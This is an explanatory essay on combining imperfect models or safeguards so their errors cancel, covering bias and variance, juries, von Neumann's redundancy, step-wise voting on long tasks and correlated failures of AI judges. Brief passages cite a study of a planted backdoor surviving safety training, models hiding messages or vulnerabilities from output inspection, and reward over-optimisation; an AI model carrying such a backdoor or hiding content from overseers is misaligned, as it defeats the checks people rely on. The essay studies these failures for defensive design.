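# Combining Several Weak Optimisers So That Their Errors Cancel, and Why the Result Is Often Unreliable

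## What it means for errors to cancel

Designers use error cancellation when they have no single trustworthy system. They combine several imperfect ones and rely on their mistakes to offset one another. Astronomers averaged repeated sightings of a star long before computers existed, and aircraft engineers now install some flight controls in threes so that two working units can outvote a faulty third. AI developers have applied the idea to trained models, whose mistakes are harder to predict than an instrument's and tend to be similar across models.

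Suppose a hospital has to move its patient records to new software. A language model drafts plans for the move, and five scorers, each a separately trained model, predict how well each plan would turn out on a scale from 0 to 100. None of the five is especially good at this. The system averages their ratings and carries out the plan with the highest average, without a human checking it first.

Each scorer is a *component*. The *combining rule* turns the five ratings into one, here by taking their mean. The components and the rule together form the *composite*. Suppose a plan's true worth is 60 and the scorers give it 52, 66, 71, 55 and 61. The worst rating is off by 11 points and a typical one by about 6, but the mean is 61, off by only 1, because the overestimates and underestimates happened to nearly balance. Whether a designer can count on that depends on where the errors come from.

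Imagine asking just one scorer to rate the same plan many times. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so the ratings will differ. Their scatter is the *variance*, and the gap between their long-run average and the plan's true worth is the *bias*. The expected squared error is the sum of the two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A scorer that runs 10 points high on average, with a standard deviation of 15, has an expected squared error of 325, of which 100 is squared bias and 225 is variance. Averaging 25 separate ratings from it reduces the variance to 9 but leaves the squared bias at 100. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found this pattern in a real model. They collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in a multiple-choice science test and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size,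 and bias did not change. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, compares this to averaging readings from several voltmeters of the same factory model, which cancels the noise but preserves the calibration error.

So asking the same scorer again cannot remove its bias. Asking a different scorer might. If one scorer always marks down plans that use outside contractors and another always marks them up, each has a stable bias, and the two still offset in the mean. This is the reason for having five scorers and not one scorer consulted five times. What no amount of averaging removes is the part of the error that all five have in common. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set this out by writing each scorer's error as *c* + *u*, where *c* is the same for every scorer and *u* is private to one. If the private parts are independent of each other and of *c*, then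 the error of a mean over *J* scorers has variance

Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*

The private term shrinks as *J* grows, but the shared term does not depend on *J*. Bias and shared error coincide in Ferreira's voltmeters because every instrument is the same model, but they are generally different. A designer who picks components well can remove much of the bias.

Errors are *independent* when one scorer's mistake on a plan makes the others no more or less likely to be mistaken too. *Error correlation*, written ρ, measures how far two components tend to be wrong on the same cases, where 0 means their errors are uncorrelated and 1 means they are always wrong together. Language models' errors are usually not independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on about a thousand items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, though fewer than one such item would be expected if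 their errors were independent, and the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges.

### Averaging, voting and selecting

Engineers speak of "combining models" for three operations that respond to error in quite different ways.

Averaging estimates a quantity. The size and direction of each error matter, so an overestimate of 11 can cancel underestimates of 8 and 3. If the resulting number only goes into a report, the process ends there.

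In voting, the size of a component's mistake doesn't matter, so a scorer that narrowly misjudges a plan counts as much as one that misjudges it completely. On a yes-or-no question ("should the hospital carry out this plan?"), three wrong scorers out of five settle the result. Now suppose each of the five names its favourite from a long list of plans. If two name the best plan and the other three each name a different poor one, the best plan wins with two votes, although most of the voters were wrong. Ferreira measured this effect in small language models and found that voting on open-ended questions did better than a simple right-or-wrong model of voting predicted, because the wrong answers were dispersed. Voting can therefore work when the wrong votes fall on different answers, even if the errors don't offset each other arithmetically. This condition is important to both Condorcet's theorem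 on juries and von Neumann's work on reliable machines with unreliable parts.

Selecting means choosing the highest-scoring of many options. If all five scorers rate every plan 10 points too high, the composite's estimates are bad but its choice is unaffected, since the same plan still ranks first. Afrin and Shihab separate such constant offsets from errors that vary between options, and only errors that vary can change which option is chosen.

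A rare error can have little effect on the average score and still determine which plan is chosen. Suppose a hospital uses five scorers to choose a plan, and one plan in two hundred relies on a backup that nobody can restore. None of the scorers tests for this, and all of them give higher scores to plans that document their backups at length. Such a plan is worth 20 but scores 95, while sound plans score between 40 and 90. The error averages less than half a point across all plans, and a designer who audits fifty plans at random will probably not find one with the useless backup. But if the system drafts a thousand plans, about five will have it. Those plans will score higher than all the sound ones, so the system will give the hospital one of them.

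Picking the top-scored option is a form of optimisation, even when it involves no training. Suppose a program drafts twenty plans and proposes the one that a scorer rates highest. Together, the program and scorer are a *weak optimiser*, because they search for high-scoring options but consider only a few and measure them poorly. If five such pairs pool their drafts and rate all hundred by the mean of the five scorers, the combined system searches five times as many options with a less noisy measure, which makes it a stronger optimiser than any of the pairs. A designer therefore cannot assume that the combined system is too weak to find a dangerous plan just because each pair is. The averaging contributes to the problem, because once it has removed most of the error specific to individual scorers, a plan reaches the top through real quality or through an error that all five scorers share.

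*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes experiments with an arrangement much like the hospital's. The experiments used five reward models, which are trained to score outputs as people would, and a separate "gold" model that stood in for true quality. Using the five together almost always worked better than using one. But with noise in 25% of the training labels, choosing the candidate with the highest mean score still led to over-optimisation. Past some point, harder selection raised the ensemble's score while the gold score fell.

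### Three uses for a composite

The hospital's scorers all estimate the same thing, so their errors can literally cancel. Designers also build composites that don't use averaging.

Suppose the hospital gives the whole job to a group of AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as produce text. One agent surveys the old database, another writes the conversion code and a third tests it. A mistake by the first agent cancels only if a later agent notices and repairs it, and the next agent may just as easily build on it. The hospital gains capability, because a group of agents can do things that none of its members can. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report: one agent finds the company filings, another extracts the figures, another runs the analysis and a coordinator writes it up. The example is part of an argument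 that general intelligence might first appear in a network of limited agents. That is a hypothesis, but it is hard to dispute that a group can exceed its members, so weak parts do not guarantee a weak and therefore safe system. A group of well-behaved agents does not automatically behave well either, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), a critique of Paul Christiano's plan to build capable systems out of weaker, well-behaved agents.

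The remaining use is layered safeguards, which engineers call defence in depth. The hospital might filter the drafts, restrict what the system can delete, require a person to sign off and keep an offline copy of the records. Each layer has gaps, and the design works as long as another layer covers each one. The relevant measure is the *all-fail rate*, the share of cases on which every layer fails at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten with a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail on the same cases, the all-fail rate is one in ten, even though each safeguard fails no more often than before, and the hospital would have done better with the single good safeguard.

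AI safety researchers turn to composites because they do not fully trust any one method or model. Dung and Mai argue that catastrophic risks demand extremely high reliability, which no known technique can plausibly provide alone. Their evidence includes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in a model, a hidden trigger that causes bad behaviour, and found that three standard training methods applied jointly could fail to remove it. That result supports their pessimism about single techniques, but it also shows that combined techniques can fail. Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect no individual measure to suffice, and they say the strength of their own layered proposal depends on failures being "largely uncorrelated".

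Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start from a different difficulty. A model can hide a message in an image, or a vulnerability in a long piece of code, in ways that provably escape anyone who inspects only the output. This makes it hard to certify a particular model as safe. They suggest it may be more realistic to assume that some fraction of several independently developed models is safe, without knowing which, and to design a combining rule that needs only this assumption. The approach depends heavily on the models being independent, as does the arithmetic of the ten safeguards.

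### Four ways cancellation fails

1. The components share an error, so the combining rule passes it on intact and their agreement looks like confirmation.
2. One component is wildly wrong and drags the combined result far from where the others would have put it.
3. The harms do not offset each other even where the errors do, because acting on an overestimate can cause damage that no later underestimate repairs.
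4. Selection seeks out whatever error the combining rule has left behind.

A wildly wrong component is a particular problem for the mean. If four scorers rate a plan at 60 and a broken one returns 1,000, the mean is 248. Capping scores at 100 limits the damage, but the broken scorer can still raise the mean to 68, enough to beat a plan that all five scorers rate at 65. Engineers call this kind of fault, in which a component may give any output, including the most damaging one, an *arbitrary failure* or Byzantine failure. When models produce outputs instead of ratings, the counterpart of the mean is to pick one model at random and use its answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a single unsafe member compromises such a mixture. If one of five models always gives an unsafe answer, the mixture gives an unsafe answer at least a fifth of the time.

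Harms that do not offset are easier to overlook, because the error statistics can be perfect. Suppose the composite overrates half of its plans by 10 points and underrates the other half by 10. Its average error is zero, but underrating a good plan delays the hospital, while overrating a bad one may lose it the records, and these harms do not offset each other. Hägele and colleagues raise a related difficulty for their own remedy, which is to average many attempts. This works on exam questions, but a system that acts in the world usually cannot return to its starting point and try again. The hospital can collect thirty-two ratings of a plan, but it cannot carry out the migration thirty-two times and average the results.

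A remedy for one of these failures may not fix another. Replacing the mean with a median would limit the broken scorer's influence, but the hospital would still get the useless backup plan, since all five scorers rate it at 95.

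## Work out what independent errors would deliver

If errors are independent, combining components works remarkably well, and the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Take averaging first. Suppose that each of the hospital's scorers is unbiased and has variance σ². Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of *n* ratings has variance *n*σ². Dividing the sum by *n* to get the mean divides the variance by *n*²:

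Var(mean) = *n*σ²/*n*² = σ²/*n*

If each scorer's error has a standard deviation of 15 points, the mean of five scorers has a standard deviation of about 6.7. The gains slow down as scorers are added, because halving the typical error takes four times as many scorers. A hospital that wanted a standard deviation of 1 point would need 225 scorers.

The formula applies only to scorers of equal quality. If one scorer has variance 100 and another has variance 900, their average has variance (100 + 900)/4 = 250, so the hospital would do better to use the first scorer alone. The worse scorer can still help if the designer knows both variances, because weighting each scorer in inverse proportion to its variance lowers the combined variance to 90.

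### Juries and triple redundancy

Voting improves faster than averaging. Suppose three voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The factor of 3 is there because any one of the three voters could be the one who is wrong. With five voters, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are right, which has a probability of 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837. With 25 voters, the probability is about 98%.

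By the same calculation, majority voting lowers accuracy when each voter is usually wrong. At 40% accuracy, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time and a majority of five only 31.7%. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result, now called his jury theorem, in 1785. It assumes independent voters who are each right with the same probability *p*. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty if *p* is above one half and zero if *p* is below one half.

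To see why one half is the dividing line, take a jury of 2*m* + 1 voters and add two more. The newcomers can change the verdict only if the jury was split by a single vote. If the right answer led by one, it loses when both newcomers are wrong. If it trailed by one, it wins when both are right. Subtracting the losses from the gains leaves a net change in accuracy of

C(2*m*+1, *m*) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]ᵐ⁺¹ × (2*p* − 1)

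where C(2*m*+1, *m*) is the number of ways to pick *m* voters out of 2*m* + 1. For *m* = 1 and *p* = 0.7 this is 3 × 0.21² × 0.4, or 5.3 percentage points, which is the step from 78.4% to 83.7%. Only the last factor can be negative, so an extra pair of voters helps if *p* is above one half and hurts if it is below. Just above one half the help is slight. Voters who are right 51% of the time need a jury of nearly seven thousand to reach 95%.

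Engineers know the three-voter case as triple redundancy. Install three copies of a part that fails with probability ε and take the majority output. The result is wrong if exactly two copies fail, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε), or if all three do, which has probability ε³. The total is

3ε² − 2ε³

A failure rate of 1% becomes about 0.03%, and a rate of one in a thousand becomes about three in a million. The vote reduces the failure rate by a larger factor when the parts are more reliable.

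### Machines whose voting parts also fail

That calculation assumes that whatever counts the votes never fails. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped this assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures from 1952 that he published in 1956. He asked whether a machine could be reliable when every part of it, including the parts that vote, sometimes fails at random.

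One limit is immediate. Some part produces the final output, and the machine cannot be more reliable than that part. The more serious danger is that errors build up on the way there. Von Neumann worked with a "majority organ", a part that reads three input lines and outputs whatever most of them carry, but malfunctions with probability ε. Suppose the three lines ought to agree, and each is independently wrong with probability η. The output is wrong if the organ works and most of its inputs are wrong, or if it malfunctions and most of its inputs are right. Together these give an output error of

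ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The second term contains the triple-redundancy formula, and the first is the noise that the voting part adds. If the output lines feed further rounds of voting, the whole formula applies again in each round. With ε = 1%, lines that start out wrong 10% of the time are wrong 3.7% of the time after one round, 1.4% after two and about 1.0% in the long run. Voting never removes that last 1%, but it keeps the error from growing. With ε = 20%, the error rate of the same lines rises from 10% to 22%, 27% and 31% over the first three rounds, and eventually reaches 50%, where the lines carry no information.

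The noise threshold is ε = 1/6. Even a perfect round of voting removes at most 9.6 percentage points of error, which it does when about 21% of the lines are wrong. If the voting parts add errors faster than the votes remove them, further rounds make things worse. Below the threshold, a designer can hold errors at a low level through as many rounds as the machine needs.

A machine must compute as well as vote, and computing is more vulnerable to errors. When an organ combines three lines that can legitimately differ, one wrong line may be enough to change the result, and the error can rise to as much as ε + 3η. Von Neumann's solution was to follow each computing step with a restoring step, in which majority organs vote on copies of the result. His simplest design works only if ε is below 0.73%, a much stricter limit than 1/6. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence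 of noise* (2023) gives the two limits separate names, a denoising threshold and a computation threshold.

This simplest design triples the number of parts for every further step of depth, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts. The modest overhead that *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* associates with the result must therefore come from a different design. To avoid this growth, von Neumann replaced each line with a bundle of *N* lines that all carry the same message. If at least 93% of the lines are on, the bundle means yes. If at most 7% are on, it means no, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. When a bundle drifts, restoring steps push it back towards all on or all off.

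The restoring steps need errors to be independent, but the construction tends to make them correlated. Each majority organ's output splits into three lines to keep the bundle at full size, so those three lines are always right or wrong together. If the same three went into the next majority organ, the vote would achieve nothing. He therefore shuffled the lines between stages so that each organ votes on lines from different sources.

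With bundles, the parts can fail up to 1.07% of the time. Von Neumann calculated that, at a failure rate of 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 3% of operations, one of 5,000 lines in a few per million, and one of 10,000 lines in two or three per ten billion. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run eight hours between errors. He called this impractical with the technology of the day, but 25% more lines would have made the machine 1,600 times as reliable.

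Every design has some noise limit, not only his. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, works through a proof by Evans and Schulman that treats noise as lost information. A part that errs with probability ε in either direction passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information that reaches it. Extra wiring gives the information more routes to the output, but parts with three inputs can at most triple the routes at each level. Once 3(1 − 2ε)² falls to 1, at a noise level of about 21%, the extra routes can no longer make up for the losses. Above that level, no arrangement of such parts, however large, can reliably compute a function of many inputs.

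### A million steps without an error

Ferreira proposes applying the construction to chains of language models. Every few steps, several models would check the work so far and vote on corrections. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had already built a similar system, MAKER, which votes after every step.

They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading models of the time, working alone, usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks and almost never with many more. A model that gets 99% of moves right makes its first error after about a hundred moves on average, and its chance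 of getting a million moves right in a row has more than four thousand zeros after the decimal point.

MAKER makes a fresh model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns one move and the resulting position, both of which go into the next prompt. No prompt contains a long history, and the vote takes place before an error in one step can spread to later steps.

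For each move, the system keeps asking the model until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. To find how often the right answer wins, suppose that each vote is right with probability *p* and that all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse, which gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence is more probable than its mirror image by a factor of (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ, and that factor is the same for every such pair. The odds in favour of the right answer are therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ to 1, which makes the accuracy of a step

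1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

A task of *s* steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power *s*. At *p* = 0.99, each extra vote of required lead cuts the error rate of a step by a factor of about 99:

| Required lead *k* | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that a million steps all go right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
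| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of four takes little more than four calls per step, because the model is usually right and one answer usually reaches that lead quickly. A task 99 times as long would need a lead of only five. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is the main reason to think the method could scale.

Splitting the task into small steps matters as much as voting. Suppose each call produced a thousand moves and the system voted on whole sequences. At 99% accuracy per move, only about one sequence in 23,000 would be right, so the system would have to generate many wrong sequences before it got matching votes on a right one. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

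MAKER also discards as suspect any response that exceeds 750 tokens (word fragments) or breaks the required format, so it never counts as a vote. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate was about 10% in responses longer than roughly 700 tokens, against about 0.1% in shorter ones. Long responses were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The filter did more to reduce correlated errors. If every step were equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole run. This happened far more often with a lenient program that tried to repair badly formatted answers, and the strict filter reduced the number.

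For the full run they used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap OpenAI model, and required a lead of three. They had first measured the model's accuracy on a random sample of moves and calculated that a lead of three would give at least a 95% chance of success. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Step 10,241 came closest to failure. It took 18 votes, which should essentially never happen at the model's average error rate. Disk 13 was alone on one peg, and another peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. In the wrong answers, the model treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The right answer eventually won, but the model was much less reliable at this position than on average, and nobody had predicted which position it would be.

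### What these results require

The jury theorem, triple redundancy, von Neumann's machine and MAKER use different arithmetic, but they depend on much the same conditions:

1. On every step, each component does better than chance. For a yes-or-no question this means being right more than half the time.
2. The components' errors are independent.
3. There is one right answer, and components that reach it produce outputs that visibly match.
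4. The combiner is reliable, or at least fails rarely enough to stay below the noise threshold.

When there are many possible answers, "better than chance" only means that the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. That is how voting raised a small model's accuracy from 47% to 63% in Ferreira's arithmetic tests.

Towers of Hanoi fully meets the third and fourth conditions. The strategy in the prompt allows exactly one next move from each position, so correct answers are identical and an ordinary program can count them without error. The puzzle is also already divided into steps. Because the correct move is known for every position, Meyerson and colleagues could measure the model's accuracy and choose *k* before the full run.

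The hospital's migration offers none of this. If the hospital asks five models for a script that converts the allergy records, it may get five different scripts that all work, and a vote that counts exact matches would give each script one vote. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could decide which answers are equivalent. That would allow voting on such tasks, but the combiner would again be a fallible component, which is the problem von Neumann had to solve. Someone also has to divide the migration into steps, and a mistake in the division can ruin the result even if every step is carried out perfectly.

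Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They distinguish *execution*, carrying out a known plan, from *insight*, finding one, and their main experiment tests only execution. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, they had models propose ways to split each problem and vote on the proposals as well as on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. This is some evidence that voting can help divide a problem into steps, although each multiplication problem has one right answer that anyone can check.

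Even a task with a known plan and a unique answer can break the first condition. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried step-by-step voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two equal blocks of coloured pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. As in MAKER, each prompt contained the winning strategy and each call made one move. The solution takes only 195 moves with 13 pieces a side, whereas MAKER managed a million. Yet with a required lead of three votes, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 76% of the time with 11 pieces a side, 16% with 12 and never with 13.

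The difference lay in how the errors were distributed. On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. On Checkers Jumping it was close to zero on most steps but above 50% on a few, typically because the model lost count of a long row of identical red pieces. More votes cannot fix such a step, and one is enough to make the whole task fail. If the model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, MAKER's formula gives an accuracy of 23% with a lead of three votes and under 2% with a lead of ten. Condorcet's theorem predicts this decline when voters are wrong more often than right.

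Pushkin and Abbé got past some of these steps by asking the model a different question. When a model's votes on a move disagree, their method has it predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then pools what those predictions imply for the disputed move. A model that miscounts from one starting point may count correctly from another. Success with o4-mini rose to 100%, 56% and 76% for 11, 12 and 13 pieces, but the method used four to five times as many tokens. It also looks ahead only when votes disagree, and on the largest puzzles they tried, GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model often voted unanimously for a wrong move. For those runs they had to raise the number of initial votes to 70 to make a false consensus less likely.

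Hard steps also make it difficult to get independent errors by asking one model repeatedly. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which applies step-by-step voting to business tasks, assumes that errors are independent across calls because each call has a different random seed. But different seeds make only the random part of each answer independent. Suppose a model is always right on 999 steps out of a thousand and always wrong on the remaining one. Its average error rate is one in a thousand, so if its errors were independent, two votes on the same step would both be wrong one time in a million. They are actually both wrong one time in a thousand, so voting does not reduce the errors. Von Neumann recognised a version of this problem in his own work. He had given every part the same constant failure rate, which he called "an unrealistic assumption" because real failure rates vary with the inputs,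 over time and from part to part.

For steps on which the model is usually wrong, *The Six Sigma Agent* recommends dividing the step further or giving it to a more capable model. This is sensible if the designer can identify such steps. The designer of a puzzle-solving system can do so by comparing the votes with the known solution. The hospital's migration has no known solution, and a unanimous vote looks the same whether the step is easy or the model always gets it wrong.

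## Measure how often the components fail together

Agreement among scorers is informative only if they tend to fail on different cases. A designer can measure this with a sample of cases that have known answers. The hospital could get one by trying a few hundred migration plans on a copy of its database and having staff check what happened to the records. The results would form a table with a row for each plan, a column for each scorer, and a mark wherever a scorer misjudged a plan. The column totals show how accurate each scorer is, but not whether the scorers misjudged the same plans. Five scorers are much better than one only if their marks mostly fall in different rows.

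### The effective number of components

The algebra is simplest for ratings. Suppose that all *n* scorers have error variance σ² and that every pair has error correlation ρ, so each pair has covariance ρσ². The variance of the sum of the ratings is *n* variances plus *n*(*n* − 1) covariances. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the mean:

Var(mean) = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²]/*n*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

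This has the same form as Afrin and Shihab's formula, with ρσ² as the shared part that adding scorers does not reduce. If each scorer's error has a standard deviation of 15 points and ρ is 0.4, the mean of five scorers has a standard deviation of 10.8 points, compared with 6.7 if their errors were independent. With a thousand scorers, it would still be 9.5.

The *effective number of components* is the number of independent scorers that would do equally well. The mean of *m* independent scorers has variance σ²/*m*, and setting this equal to the expression above gives

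effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ. Survey statisticians have used the formula since the 1960s, because people interviewed in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers and so provide less information than the same number of people chosen independently.

| Error correlation ρ | 5 components | 9 components | 100 components | Limit 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
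| 0 | 5 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the scorers have equal variances, the average ρ over all pairs gives the exact answer, even when the correlation differs from pair to pair.

Correlation doesn't detect a shared error that is the same on every plan, because it depends only on how errors vary from plan to plan. Five scorers that all rate plans 10 points too high on average can have ρ = 0 and an effective number of five, but their mean will still be 10 points too high on average. A designer who averages ratings therefore needs to know the panel's average error as well as its effective number.

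For right-or-wrong verdicts, count each wrong verdict as 1 and each right one as 0. If two scorers have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and both are wrong on a share *b* of the cases, their error correlation is

ρ = (*b* − *p*₁*p*₂)/√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two scorers each misjudge 20 plans out of 100. If their errors were independent, both would misjudge the same plan about four times. If this happens ten times instead, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.38.

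### Nine judges and thirty-two judges

Guneet Kohli applied these formulas to AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The nine judges came from seven model families, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each item was a pair of sentences, and on the main dataset the judge decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer.

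On the 1,000 items of the main dataset, the correlation averaged 0.39 over the 36 pairs of judges and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The nine judges had an effective number of 2.18. An average panel of five had an effective number of 1.96, so the last four judges added only 0.22. On two further datasets of 1,000 items, the effective number for all nine judges was 2.35 and 2.48.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the main items. Kohli measured how often each judge confused each pair of labels, then simulated independent votes with the same error rates. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, when only about 0.02% would be expected if their errors were independent.

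Some of this could be because hard items are hard for everyone. Kohli allowed for that by sorting the items into three levels of difficulty, based on how much the human labellers disagreed, and simulating each level separately. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 13.5% with ten levels. But this method would miss any item that is easy for people and hard for every model.

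A more serious problem is that the most common human label may not be the right answer. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and some of these may be matters of opinion. But they can't explain the whole result, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Kohli also tried cleverer ways to combine the votes. One gave more weight to accurate judges, and another, the Dawid–Skene method, estimated each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. Choosing weights to offset the measured correlations closed 21% of the gap on a fourth dataset but lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 86.2% on one of the others.

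More judges do not seem to help either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 judges on the same three kinds of task and got effective numbers between 1.97 and 2.23. They also found that the number of people the panel could match depended on its purpose. The 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people at reproducing how human opinion splits on each item, and matched 4.2 to 6.5 people in the variety of their errors. Greater variety can also come with a larger error in the panel's combined answer, as it did in a panel of four judges that Li and colleagues constructed. A claim about an effective number therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of error.

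Kohli's estimate stabilised after 200 to 300 items, few enough for the hospital to manage. The hospital would have to repeat the measurement for a different panel or a different kind of task.

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, describes a panel of 21 judge configurations that outperformed each of its members, even though it had an average correlation of 0.36 and an effective number of about 2.6.

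The effective number can also stay the same when accuracy improves, because it averages over all cases, while changing one vote matters only in close ones. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven AI judges assess 3,241 computer programs, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the available tests. The effective number did not measurably change, but accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6% when the replaced vote came from the majority side. All of the gain came from programs that had split the judges four to three, about 16% of the total, since changing one vote cannot overturn a five-to-two majority. Using the test result alone, without the judges, raised accuracy to 87.6%. That comparison favours the tests, because a program counted as correct if it passed the full set of tests, including the fifth that were run.

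### The all-fail rate

Many combining rules return one component's answer. A majority vote does this, and so does a router, a program that sends each question to whichever model seems most likely to get it right. When every component is wrong, any rule of this kind returns a wrong answer. If β is the all-fail rate, then

accuracy ≤ 1 − β

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this to work out that such a rule can improve on the best single component by at most that component's error rate minus β. If the hospital's best scorer misjudges 12 plans in 100 and all five scorers misjudge 5 of those, the other four can correct at most 7.

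The limit does not apply to averages, or to rules that build a new answer out of parts of several others. In the first example of the hospital's ratings, all five scorers were wrong about a plan worth 60, but their mean was off by only 1.

A low all-fail rate also does not mean the composite works well. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 5.1% of the main items, so a perfect selection rule could have reached 94.9% accuracy, but the majority vote reached 72.0%. On most of the items the vote got wrong, at least one judge was right, but none of the combining rules could reliably select that judge.

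### Why pairwise correlation cannot reveal it

It would be convenient to calculate the all-fail rate from the correlations between pairs. This is impossible with three or more components, as Chen shows with a small example. Suppose each of three components is wrong half the time, and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time. That is the overlap that chance would produce, so every pairwise correlation is zero and the effective number is three. Here are three patterns of error that fit this description:

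| Pattern of errors | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None wrong a quarter of the time; otherwise exactly two, each pair equally often | 0 | 3/4 |
| Fully independent | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| All three wrong a quarter of the time; otherwise exactly one, each equally often | 1/4 | 1/4 |

These systems look identical if you compare only pairs of components, but one never fails completely and another does so a quarter of the time.

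The last column shows that the best pattern depends on the combining rule. If the components are safeguards and any one of them can stop an accident, the top row is best for the hospital because at least one safeguard always works. If the components vote, the bottom row is best because errors in the top row always come in pairs and outvote the component that is right. A designer should therefore measure how often the components fail in a combination that would defeat the actual rule. For a two-option vote, this is the share of cases in which more than half the components are wrong.

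Small correlations can hide a large common cause of failure. Suppose five safeguards share a flawed specification that makes them all fail together on 1% of cases, and that they otherwise fail independently 9% of the time. Each fails about 10% of the time overall, the correlation between any two is only 0.09, and the effective number is still 3.7. Yet all five fail together about once in 100 cases, compared with about once in 100,000 if they were independent and had the same individual failure rate. Adding more safeguards with the same flaw would not help, since they would fail on that 1% too.

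### Sixty-seven models on the same problems

Chen looked for this pattern in 67 language models from 21 providers. On 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong. That is an all-fail rate of 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%.

Chen used a standard statistical method to estimate how often all 67 language models would fail together, given how often pairs of them did. The method gives each model a hidden score on each problem, partly shared with the other models and partly its own, and counts the answer as wrong when the score falls below a cut-off. Chen adjusted the shared part until pairs failed together as often as the real pairs did. The method then predicted that all 67 would fail together on 2.1% of problems, or 2.3% when every pair had its own correlation. The real rate was about two and a half times as high.

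The discrepancy was zero for pairs of models, because Chen had fitted the prediction to pairs, and it grew steadily in larger random subsets of the 67. One would expect this if nearly every model fails on the same few problems for a common reason.

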